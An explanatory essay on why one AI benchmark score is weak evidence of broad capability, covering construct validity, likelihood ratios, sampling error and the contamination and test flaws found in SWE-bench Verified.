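# Why one benchmark score is weak evidence of AI capability, and how gains in static knowledge can hide missing long-horizon planning

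## What a benchmark score is and what people conclude from it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring them. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare AI systems, including the language models behind products such as ChatGPT. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace the practice to the late 1980s and to DARPA, the US defence research agency. DARPA had funded grand promises about machine translation and object recognition, and it wanted to measure progress towards them. It set narrow problems instead, published data for building solutions, and tested each entry on data that its builders had not seen. Freiesleben and Zezulka find it ironic that researchers now use benchmark scores to argue for general capabilities, because benchmarks were introduced to get away from such claims.

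Suppose a company announces that its new model scores 92% on a test of 200 science questions, up from 85% for the previous model, and that the new model is ready to run projects alone. Real announcements tend to be similar. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examined 139 model releases from 2025 and found that 74.5% of the announcements highlighted at least one of five popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning. The paper argues that companies frequently use their choice of benchmarks to imply that a model could replace human labour.

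The company's claim is about a capability, which is what a system can do across a stated range of tasks and conditions. The score only records what the system did on one sample of tasks. The link between the two is a construct, the ability that a benchmark's designers want to measure, such as reasoning or planning. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so the designers choose tasks to stand in for it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, gives the example of GSM8K. Its construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, its tasks are school word problems, and its scoring rule counts an answer as right if it matches the key exactly.

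### Tests made of questions

The science test in the announcement is static, meaning that its questions are separate and an answer has no effect on what comes next. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known older example, MMLU. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, collected from practice exams and other free online sources. Each question has four options, so guessing gets 25% right on average. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, scored 43.9%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 89.8%.

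Here is a made-up question in this style: "A rigid sealed flask holds an ideal gas at 300 kelvin. A heater brings the gas to 600 kelvin. By what factor does the root-mean-square speed of the molecules rise? (A) 1 (B) about 1.4 (C) 2 (D) 4." The answer is B, because this speed is proportional to the square root of the absolute temperature. A model that picks B gets the point. Its choice does not affect the next question, which might be about genetics.

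GPQA is a harder test of the same type, with graduate-level questions in chemistry, physics and biology. Companies usually report scores on its "Diamond" subset of 198 questions. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page describes these as questions that expert checkers answered correctly and that at most one of three non-experts got right. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page puts experts with doctorates at 65% on GPQA and skilled non-experts at 34%, even with access to the web. On the Vals AI list of September 2026, 26 models score above 90%, and the best scores 95.45%. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new releases because scores are clustered near the maximum.

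### Tests in which the model acts

Running a project is different because each action changes the situation that follows, and interactive tests try to reproduce this. The system taking such a test is an agent, a model run in a loop in which it acts, receives the result and acts again. To do this, the model needs a harness, the software that supplies tools, memory and instructions during the test. In one of Artificial Analysis's tests of office work, for example, the harness gives the model a command line and a web browser.

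*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent in charge of a simulated startup for a year, which takes hundreds of turns. The agent starts with $200,000, manages employees and chooses which contracts to take. It sees only part of the situation, and some clients work against it. Payroll grows during the year, so a poor contract taken early can still cost the company money much later. *E-Commerce Bench* (Qwen Team at Alibaba, 2026) is a similar but longer test in which the agent runs several online shops over thousands of steps while promotions, natural disasters and supply shocks keep changing what customers want.

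Long-horizon planning is choosing and revising many dependent actions towards a goal whose success shows only much later. Environment adaptation is working out the rules and goals of an unfamiliar situation by acting in it. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests this by giving a model games without instructions. Business simulations mainly require planning, but they also require some adaptation. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), which simulates 500 days at a startup, lists adapting to a changing world among the skills it is meant to test, along with gathering information from noisy sources and coordinating many moving parts. The question about the flask requires none of these skills, because it provides all the information and four answers to choose from.

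### The inferences inside the announcement

The company bases a claim about unsupervised work on 184 correct answers. Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing, proposed breaking such arguments into a series of inferences and asking what supports each one. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) notes that Kane originally named four: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and implication. Later writers divided the series somewhat differently. In the announcement, the steps run from recorded answers to a score, from the score to all questions of that kind, from those questions to an ability, and from the ability to performance in use.

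To score a model, a program finds its choice in each reply and compares it with an answer key. Vals AI's program searches for a few fixed phrases, such as "answer is (C)". Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests, gives no points on GPQA Diamond for an answer in the wrong format, so some models have scored lower than random guessing would. Part of the rise from 85% to 92% could therefore come from better answer formatting. The answer key can also be wrong. Baack and colleagues cite a review of Humanity's Last Exam, another popular question test, which found that about 29% of its text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that directly conflicted with peer-reviewed evidence. More than 60% of mentions of the test in the 2025 announcements came after the review appeared.

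Those 200 questions matter as a sample of all questions of that kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify generalizing from a sample to the rest: the test data are independent of the model, the items are independent draws from a single population, and there are enough of them.

The number of questions is the easiest to check. If a model scores 92% on 200 questions, the standard error from the random choice of questions is about 2 percentage points. Epoch AI measured OpenAI's GPT-5 at 84.5% on GPQA, with a standard error of 2.2 points, so the 85.7% that OpenAI published is consistent with Epoch's result. A gap of seven points is probably not due to chance alone.

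The other two conditions cause more trouble. If a model's training data contains test questions or answers, which is called contamination, the test is no longer independent of the model. Designers also often use whatever questions are readily available, which Bean and colleagues found in 27% of the benchmarks they reviewed. They point out that a mathematics exam written for students without calculators uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a good score on it would not predict performance on larger numbers.

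Researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a standard benchmark for classifying photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. If the science test behaves similarly, a model's lead over the previous model is more likely to hold up on new questions than its exact score of 92%.

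Suppose the model would answer 92% of all such questions correctly. Several descriptions of its ability would still fit. It may reason well about science, recall a great deal of textbook science, or be good at spotting the right option among four. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, draws on the philosopher Nelson Goodman's point that the same observations can support rival generalizations that agree on every case so far and disagree on the next. Distinguishing between these descriptions takes a different sort of task, since another thousand questions from the same source might not do it.

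Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3 could state the rule for the order of operations in arithmetic but completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. Testing only whether it could state the rule, or only whether it could apply it, would not have revealed this gap.

A company's label for a test does not establish which ability the test measures. LiveCodeBench's designers describe it as a test of coding, but Baack and colleagues found that only 53.7% of the releases that used it presented it that way. Others classified it as a test of reasoning or agent work. The label "science" can also mislead, since chemistry and physics make up 90% of GPQA Diamond. The degree to which a score supports claims about an ability is called construct validity.

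**From ability to performance in use.** Even if the model reasons well about science, that doesn't show it is "ready to run projects alone." That claim is about the model and its harness together, doing different work, where success means that the project turns out well. Reynolds describes a real case in which a similar inference failed. Vendors advertised legal-research tools as free of hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) because the tools drew on trusted legal databases. A preregistered evaluation then found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. The databases may have been as good as the vendors said, but nobody had shown that a good database produces reliable answers.

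Working "alone" is a further demand, because no person will catch a mistake before later work depends on it. The decision to hand over the project also depends on how much harm a failure would do. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat that decision as a separate inference, and in their view even a sound reading of a score does not by itself justify acting on it. The same 92% might be enough to let the model draft a project plan but far from enough to let it spend the budget.

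Following Kane, they compare the argument to a bridge, in which one failed span can bring down the conclusion. Reynolds adds that the spans also have to meet, which is easy to overlook when different people build them. For example, a model might answer 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts, and lawyers might catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a product built on it. If the product fails to find the controlling case one time in five, and the lawyers check only the citations in the drafts, a fifth of the finished memos would be defective even though both figures are accurate.

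### Two claims, and what "weak" means

The announcement raises two issues. The first is the claim that a single score is only weak evidence of a broad capability. The second is the claim that a rise in static scores, here from 85% to 92%, can hide missing long-horizon planning. A model can gain seven points by learning more chemistry without getting better at steering a project, and the test would not show the difference.

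Some evidence suggests that this happens in practice. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) reports that six models with MMLU scores between 86 and 88 differed by up to 30 points on SWE-bench Verified, where an agent repairs faults in real software. The MMLU scores come from the models before their final training and the agent scores from the versions after it, so differences in that training could account for much of the spread. The MMLU scores also cover too narrow a range to show much about how the two tests relate in general. Still, the result shows that an MMLU score of 87 leaves a lot of uncertainty about how well a model does agent work.

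How weak the evidence is depends on the claim. A score of 92% is strong evidence that the new model will do well on similar science questions, as long as the sample was fair. It is also some evidence that the model will do well in other subjects. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that scores on different benchmarks are highly correlated, even across seemingly unrelated subjects, so a model with a high science score tends to do well elsewhere. Epoch AI leaves open whether this reflects some underlying general capability or companies simply working on every area at once.

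An observation is weak evidence for a claim when it would be nearly as likely if the claim were false. A model that could run a scientific project alone would very probably score above 90% on the company's test, but so might a model that knows the science and loses track of the project after a week. A low score can therefore be stronger evidence than a high one. A score of 30% would be a good reason to doubt that the model could manage the project, while a score of 92% removes that reason but adds little evidence that it could.

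## When a test measures the ability it names

A capability covers a range of tasks and conditions, and a benchmark samples part of that range by one method, such as multiple-choice questions. Two systems can also reach the same score by different means. If these premises are right, no single benchmark can define a capability, because a system could do well on a reasoning test, for example, and still lack much of what people mean by reasoning. Yet people often treat a benchmark as if it defined the ability in its name, and consider a model good at reasoning once it does well on a reasoning test.

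### Testing the premises

A broad capability covers a range of tasks. Someone who hears that a model can reason, for example, will expect it to reason about matters outside the test. Other abilities are narrow enough for one kind of task to cover them, such as Bean and colleagues' example of finding a way across a two-dimensional map. They contrast it with "agentic capabilities", which include recognising what a user wants and producing structured output. In their review, 61.2% of the definitions described a combination of abilities like this, and 36.5% described a single ability. So the premise that a capability covers a range of tasks holds for most of what benchmarks name, but not for some narrow skills.

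The claim about sampling is easiest to check on benchmarks that their designers presented as general. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) examined two of these, ImageNet and GLUE, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. GLUE is a set of English language-understanding tasks. Its designers gathered 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues, then dropped many because of licensing problems, awkward formats or too little room for improvement. The final set has two tasks on single sentences, two on similarity and paraphrase, and four on inference. None of them explores pragmatics, the way context changes what a sentence conveys. ImageNet has geographic gaps, with 45% of its images coming from the United States and 1% from China.

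Raji and colleagues argue that a bigger benchmark would not solve the problem. They compare it to a museum in a children's book that claims to hold everything in the world, which adding more rooms would not fix. A small sample can still support broad conclusions if it is drawn at random from a list, as when a pollster learns about millions of voters from a thousand of them. But there is no list of all the tasks that require language understanding, so nobody can draw a random sample of them. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used any random sampling. Even a perfect sample of questions would still test the model by only one method.

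Equal test scores can have different causes. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) mentions a US Navy aptitude test on relative movement that turned out to involve both spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning. Two recruits could presumably earn the same mark, one by picturing the movement and the other by calculating it. A language model can likewise reach a correct answer by reasoning, by recall, or by using clues in the answer options.

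Designers can rule out some of these ways to get a high score. If a program generates fresh pairs of twelve-digit numbers and requires the full product, it is almost impossible to score well through recall or lucky guesses, so a high score is good evidence of skill at multiplication. Many benchmarks still leave room for guessing or recall. In the same review, 40.0% of benchmarks used multiple choice at least in part, and 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks.

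The argument therefore applies to broad terms such as "reasoning" and "planning", and much less to narrow skills with well-guarded tests. It also concerns only whether a score defines an ability, and a score that doesn't can still be evidence of that ability.

### If the ability is just what the test measures

Someone could reject the argument by denying that the ability is anything beyond the score. The idea comes from Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist whose laboratory reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had achieved before. All existing gauges broke down at such pressures, so Bridgman had to ask what "pressure" meant without them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) quotes his 1927 answer: "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". Some psychologists adopted the approach. Edward Tolman, for instance, treated hunger in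 rats as the time since they were last fed.

On this view, "reasoning" would mean a score on some named reasoning test. This has some appeal because it would end disputes between people who mean different things by the word. Such disputes are common. Bean and colleagues judged that 47.8% of the definitions they found were contested.

Defining an ability by its test is a problem because the test can then never mismeasure the ability. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of mismeasurement in bAbI, an older set of short reading puzzles. They told the models to reply with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 items ask for a two-step route, such as "west north". A model that followed the instruction got these items wrong, and 47 models scored zero on all 52. Desai and colleagues treated this as a fault in the test and left bAbI out of their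 analysis. A strict operationalist could not call it a fault, because on that view the ability is nothing more than the score.

The philosopher Carl Hempel raised a different problem, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If every way of measuring has its own concept, concepts multiply without end and science loses the links between them. MMLU and GPQA would then measure two separate abilities, MMLU-knowledge and GPQA-knowledge, and there would be no reason to expect that a model with either could do anything else. The company that announced a science score of 92% would be certain of its claim about science, but it would have no argument that its model can run projects.

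The strict view leaves out how a new measure can correct the one it was first checked against, as happened with temperature. Cronbach and Meehl describe how people first judged heat by touch, then came to trust the mercury column because its readings roughly agreed with touch. The column proved more regular, since samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Thermometers eventually replaced touch as the standard, and people could not have used them to correct touch if "hot" had meant only what a hand feels.

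Bridgman later conceded that his 1927 statement was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". A milder form survived in psychology, and benchmark designers should follow it by saying exactly what they observe and using more than one procedure to observe it.

### When the test is the whole task

None of this matters much to a user who cares about the test task itself. Cronbach and Meehl note that when a test is a sample of the work, the behaviour in it "may be an end in itself". Suppose a library wants a model to sort 40,000 scanned letters into six categories. Staff sort a random 500 by hand, and the model agrees with them on 480. The library can expect the model to get about 96% of the batch right, give or take 2 points. It doesn't need to know whether the model understands the letters or uses a shortcut, because the random sample shows how often the model's method works.

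Raji and colleagues want benchmark designers to return to concrete, well-scoped tasks like these. Shared tests in speech recognition and machine translation were originally designed for such tasks. But Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a plain-language question into a working database query.

The library still has to decide whether a 4% error rate is acceptable. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who points out that 80% accuracy may be enough for a botanist classifying irises, while a person about to eat a wild mushroom would want 99% or more. The method also becomes less practical as tasks get longer. Checking a random sample of 500 letters takes a few days, but almost no one could check a random sample of 500 year-long projects, so evaluators of planning mostly have to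 use indirect evidence.

### How psychologists came to the idea of construct validity

Psychologists had the same difficulty with traits such as anxiety, which nobody can measure directly. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what a publisher should investigate before releasing a test, and a subcommittee that included Paul Meehl first formulated construct validity. Cronbach and Meehl then set out its logic. A tester needs construct validity whenever no outside measure or agreed body of content fully captures the quality being tested.

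They illustrate it with an imaginary test X. Scores on X correlate 0.50 with how much students sweat when told they have failed an exam. By itself, this shows only that X predicts sweating. X might measure anxiety or academic ambition. In further studies, X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but negligibly with social class and career aims. Anxiety becomes the better explanation, because we would expect a different pattern if X measured ambition.

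Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the laws that connect a construct to other constructs and to observations. The claim that a test measures anxiety depends on this network's predictions, and repeated failures of those predictions count against it. A single failure is harder to interpret because either the test or the theory may be wrong. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) recommends the same approach for language models. It argues, in part, that an evaluator can use a network without first deciding whether constructs such as reasoning really exist inside a model.

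For planning, a network might include the predictions that a model does better when it learns of a deadline earlier, and that its planning score stays about the same when it has only learned more chemistry. If the score rose with chemistry knowledge, there would be reason to doubt that the test measures planning.

Two cases from the 1955 paper bear on the rise from 85% to 92% in the company's announcement. In the first case, coaching raises a pupil's test mark. If it also improves the pupil's schoolwork, the test remains a good measure of intellectual functioning, but if it improves only the mark, the test is a poor one. The same check applies to a model that its developers have trained on exam-style questions. In the second case, the psychologist Stanley Porteus found that patients who had undergone brain surgery did worse on his maze test but showed no impairment on conventional verbal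 tests. He concluded that the maze was the better measure of "planfulness". His finding shows that a verbal test can fail to detect a loss of planning, but it is evidence about people and does not show how language models fail.

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, changed "valid" from a description of a test to a description of how someone interprets its scores. That interpretation needs support, and Messick named two ways it can go wrong. In construct underrepresentation, the test is too narrow to cover important parts of the ability. In construct-irrelevant variance, the score partly reflects something other than the ability.

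Factors other than the ability being tested can raise or lower scores. Difficult wording lowers the marks of poor readers on a science test. Familiar material raises marks, as when a musician in a sight-reading exam already knows the piece. Contamination raises a language model's scores in the same way.

### Four kinds of evidence

Messick treats the older "types" of validity as different kinds of evidence about what a score means. Four of them come up often in work on benchmarks.

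**Content validity** is the degree to which a test's items represent all the material the tester cares about. GSM8K, the set of school word problems, has fairly good content validity. Its designers had people write new problems from a diverse set of prompts, and Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics. They are more cautious about using it to test logical reasoning, because its problems cover only a small part of that ability.

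**Predictive validity** is how well a score predicts a later outcome. A software firm might give ten models a coding quiz in January, then measure in June how much of each model's code its engineers had kept. If the two rankings agree, the quiz is useful to the firm even if nobody knows which ability it measures. Cronbach and Meehl make the same point about an employer who doesn't care whether workers can manipulate blocks but uses a block test because it predicts something that matters.

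**Convergent validity** requires that different ways of measuring the same ability agree. SG-Bench, a set of safety tests, includes a multiple-choice test of whether models refuse harmful requests. Desai and colleagues found that this test's ranking of models was closer to the rankings from other multiple-choice tests than to those from refusal tests with written replies. The refusal tests therefore fail to converge, and the finding doesn't show which format better measures what people mean by refusal.

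**Discriminant validity** requires that a test not agree too closely with tests of other abilities. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions such as "Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong?" The correct choice is that the question can't be answered. A model may choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that the average correlation of BBQ's accuracy score with reasoning tests was 0.15 higher than with bias tests. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model.

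### Two abilities measured by two methods

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) showed how to check convergence and discrimination together. In their account, every test combines an ability with a method, and both affect the score. To separate the two effects, a researcher needs to measure at least two abilities with at least two methods.

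In this invented example, 40 models take two quizzes and two simulations. One quiz tests scientific knowledge, and the other tests planning by asking which of four project schedules is best. One simulation tests scientific knowledge by having an agent answer customers' chemistry queries at a help desk, and the other tests planning by having it run a shop for a year. Each number is the correlation between the models' scores on two tests.

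| | Knowledge quiz | Planning quiz | Knowledge simulation | Planning simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge quiz | – | | | |
| Planning quiz | 0.80 | – | | |
| Knowledge simulation | 0.45 | 0.38 | – | |
| Planning simulation | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.75 | – |

The planning quiz correlates 0.40 with the planning simulation, so the two agree somewhat, which is the minimum for convergence. The quiz should also correlate more with the planning simulation than with the knowledge simulation, which tests a different ability by a different method. It does, but only by 0.40 to 0.38, and with 40 models a gap that small could easily be chance. Finally, the planning quiz should correlate more with the planning simulation than with the knowledge quiz, but its correlation with the knowledge quiz is much higher, at 0.80. A model's score on the planning quiz is therefore better evidence of how it does on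 quizzes than of how well it plans.

Without the simulations, a company would have seen only the 0.80 correlation between the two quizzes, and might have wrongly concluded that knowledgeable models plan well. If the planning quiz had instead correlated 0.80 with the planning simulation and about 0.40 with every other test, that would have been good evidence that it measured planning.

Real data can look worse than the invented table. Campbell and Fiske reviewed published studies and found that the method of measurement usually affected scores more than the trait being measured. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

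### How AI benchmarks measure up

Bean and colleagues looked for signs that benchmark designers do this kind of work. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences and used keywords to narrow these to 2,189. A language model screened out papers that were clearly off topic, leaving 522. Expert reviewers, 29 in all, read these and kept 445. They recorded how each paper defined its target, chose its tasks, scored the answers and defended its claims.

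Most papers (78.2%) defined what their benchmark was meant to measure. Excluding the definitions that the reviewers considered contested, about four in ten benchmarks had a definition on which most experts would agree. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave some evidence of construct validity, and 35.2% compared the new benchmark with others for similar abilities. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

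The 53.4% figure probably overstates how many benchmarks are valid. It counts papers that offered some support, even if that was only a suggestion that the design reflects what users want. When two people reviewed the same paper, their agreement beyond chance was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect). The review also left out benchmarks that companies published outside these conferences, so the shares may differ for some of the tests in product announcements.

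Unlike that review, which examined what designers wrote, Desai and colleagues examined models' scores. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety, and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure. They dropped four because the top models barely differed from mid-ranked ones, and another four, including bAbI, because formatting distorted the rankings. For the other 48, they asked whether models rank similarly on tests of the same concept and differently on tests of different concepts.

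Model rankings on a test labelled "reasoning" often matched those on a test labelled "knowledge" as closely as they matched those on another "reasoning" test.

The individual answers led to the same result. Desai and colleagues used a standard formula from educational testing, in which the chance that model m answers item i correctly is 1 / (1 + e^−(θₘ − bᵢ)), where θₘ is the model's ability and bᵢ is the item's difficulty. They fitted it to pairs of benchmarks, once with a single θ for each model and once with a separate θ for each model on each benchmark, and then predicted answers that they had set aside. If two benchmarks measure different abilities, separate values should predict better. On an accuracy scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, separate values improved the predictions by 0.011 on average for a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test, and by 0.016 for two reasoning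 tests. Reasoning tests therefore differed slightly more from one another than from knowledge tests.

The correlation between two tests depended more on whether they shared an answer format than on whether they were named for the same concept. For this comparison, Desai and colleagues sorted the tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal into multiple choice, short answers checked against a key, and written answers graded by another model. They estimated that a shared format added 0.275 to the correlation between two tests and a shared concept added 0.138.

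The benchmarks graded by another model were all safety tests, so no reasoning test in the comparison had that format. Multiple-choice and short-answer tests were not clearly separated from each other. Much of the effect of format may therefore come from the difference between model-graded refusal tests and all the other tests, so the two numbers do not establish a general rule about benchmarks.

Several things could also explain why reasoning and knowledge did not separate. The labels may be wrong, or the tests may draw on the same skills. The procedure may have contributed, because multiple-choice answers were limited to five tokens, too few to write out any reasoning. The models also ranged from very small to very large. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age. Reasoning and knowledge could be correlated in a similar way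 if models improve at everything as they grow. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the influence of such a general factor, a single statistical dimension behind much of the variation in scores. A high correlation across 53 models is therefore compatible with reasoning and knowledge being distinct abilities, and with an unusual model having one but not the other.

To save computing time, Desai and colleagues excluded every benchmark whose tasks took more than one turn, so they could not test whether planning ability is separate from knowledge.

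## How far one score should change a belief about a model

People who read an announcement usually have to judge a score before anyone has done the studies that would show what the test measures. They start with some opinion of the model, and how far the score should move it depends on two probabilities: the chance that a model with the ability would score this well, and the chance that a model without it would. Statisticians call their ratio the likelihood ratio:

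likelihood ratio = P(score if capable) / P(score if not capable)

Doctors use likelihood ratios to interpret diagnostic tests, and *Likelihood ratios* (Parikh, Parikh and colleagues, 2009) sets out the steps for eye specialists. The doctor estimates the probability of disease before the test and converts it to odds, which are the probability divided by one minus the probability. The doctor then multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio and converts the result back to a probability.

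### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A reader thinks the company's new model has a 30% chance of being able to run projects alone. Nine in ten models with that ability would score above 90% on the science test, but so would 45% of models without it. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.45 = 2. The odds start at 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43, a score above 90% doubles them to 0.86, and the new probability is 0.86 / 1.86, or about 46%.

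Counting models gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 300 can run projects, and 270 of those score above 90%. Of the 700 that can't, 315 also score above 90%. So 270 of the 585 high scorers, or 46%, can run projects. The high score raises the probability that this model can run projects from 30% to 46%, but it is still slightly more likely that it can't.

Now suppose the company uses a harder test, which only 9% of the incapable models pass. The ratio is 0.90 / 0.09 = 10. Only 63 incapable models pass alongside the 270 capable ones, and the probability rises to about 81%. The capable models pass at the same rate as before, so the result is stronger evidence only because fewer incapable models pass.

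On the original science test, 10% of capable models would score 90% or less, compared with 55% of incapable ones. The ratio is 0.18, so a score in that range lowers the probability that the model is capable from 30% to about 7%. That is a bigger change than a score above 90% produces.

Parikh and colleagues describe a ratio between 2 and 5 as a small increase in the likelihood of disease, and one above 10 as large and often conclusive. But the result also depends on the starting probability. In one of their examples, a scan with a ratio of 20 suggests glaucoma in a patient from a population where 2.5% have it. The probability rises only to about a third (they get 38% because they round along the way). They recommend repeating the calculation with several sensible starting points, which for the invented tests gives:

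| Probability before the score | After a ratio of 2 | After a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 53% |
| 30% | 46% | 81% |
| 60% | 75% | 94% |

The hardest number to estimate is the share of incapable models that would score just as well. Estimating it requires testing models already known to be unable to run projects. If 9 of 20 such models passed, the estimate would be 45%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 67%. The ratio of the capable models' pass rate to the incapable models' pass rate could then be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.9. Models from the same company also resemble one another, so 20 models may provide less evidence than 20 independent observations would.

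### Why a second test may add little

Suppose the model also passes a second test with a likelihood ratio of 2. If the two tests' errors are independent, the ratios multiply to 4 and the probability that the model is capable rises from 46% to 63%. But the incapable models that passed the science test may have memorised textbook material, and the second test may draw on the same textbooks. If 95% of the capable models that passed the first test also pass the second, and 90% of the incapable ones do, the second result has a ratio of only 1.06 and raises the probability from 46% to 47.5%.

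The same problem arises in medicine. *Advancing diagnostic certainty in Alzheimer's disease* notes that a test's likelihood ratio varies with, among other things, the results of earlier tests. Parikh and colleagues multiply the ratios for eye pressure, an optic nerve examination and a scan, and reach 98.7% certainty of glaucoma. The examination and the scan both check for damage to the same nerve fibres, so the true figure is probably somewhat lower.

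The value of a second benchmark as evidence depends on how a model that passed the first one without having the ability being tested would do on it.

### Chance in the choice of questions

A model can also score well because the test happened to include questions that suited it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a random draw from a much larger set of possible ones. If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, the standard error of its score is

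√(p(1 − p) / n)

With 300 questions and a score of 80%, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 75.5% to 84.5%. Agent benchmarks are often much smaller. *GDP.xlsx (2026)*, a test of work on professional spreadsheets, has 70 tasks, so a score near 50% has a standard error of up to 6 points.

When two models are compared, the uncertainty in both scores affects the difference between them. For the company's 92% and 85% on 200 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 3.2 points, and the 95% interval for the improvement runs from 0.8 to 13.2 points. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, because they tend to get the same questions wrong. If their results had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would narrow to 2.5 to 11.5 points. The company could report this narrower interval without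 running more tests.

The formula understates the standard error when questions come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. When Miller accounted for this in real results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34.

A model's score also varies from run to run, because models usually choose their words partly at random. The software paper *evalci (2026)* points out that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Averaging several runs of each question reduces this error, but only adding more questions can reduce the error that comes from the choice of questions.

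Leaderboards often rank models on differences smaller than these errors. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, examined the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test. The agents' scores were within 3.6 points of one another, but the test can reliably detect only differences of about 6.3 points or more. None of the 45 pairs differed significantly. The agents still had tasks left to solve, since even together they solved only 91%.

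A confidence interval around a benchmark score accounts only for random error. If half the questions were in a model's training data, adding more questions from the same source would narrow the interval but leave the score inflated.

### The SWE-bench Verified case

SWE-bench Verified was meant to be a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench, which took its tasks from problems that programmers had reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the report and the old code and writes a fix, which has to pass tests that the model doesn't see. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, with three engineers on each, and in August 2024 it published the 500 that passed the review. For more than a year, companies routinely reported scores on it.

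In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models' limitations explained the remaining failures. It picked 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

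That percentage covers only the 138 audited tasks, which were the most likely to be flawed and make up 27.6% of the benchmark. About 82 of them were flawed, or 16% of all 500 tasks. OpenAI did not audit the rest in this way, so the total could be higher.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too strict about how a programmer wrote the fix. One test imports a function named `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the task description. For example, one task describes a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests check for three because a programmer had originally fixed all three together.

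GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the Django web framework had added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then checked more widely for memorised solutions by having GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about every task, for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5 had the answers and could change its approach as it went, and another model checked that it had not given too much away in the strongest cases. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini produced the new code and the line numbers where it belonged.

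Contamination, where a model has seen the answers during training, raises the chance that a model without the ability gets a good score. The problem is worse on nearly impossible tasks. A pass on one of these is better evidence of memory than of skill, because a skilled programmer who had never seen the fix would almost always fail.

The post does not estimate how many points contamination added to any model's score. A model that remembers a fix might also have been able to write it unaided. The evidence shows that the scores are unreliable measures of programming ability, but it doesn't show that the models are poor programmers.

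The tests on SWE-bench Verified also let bad fixes through. Dong, Zhan and Hu used results from a set of stricter tests, which rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing fixes. If those tests are right, a score of 78% would fall to about 64%. Because the benchmark rejects some good fixes too, nobody can tell from the overall score how far the two kinds of error cancel out.

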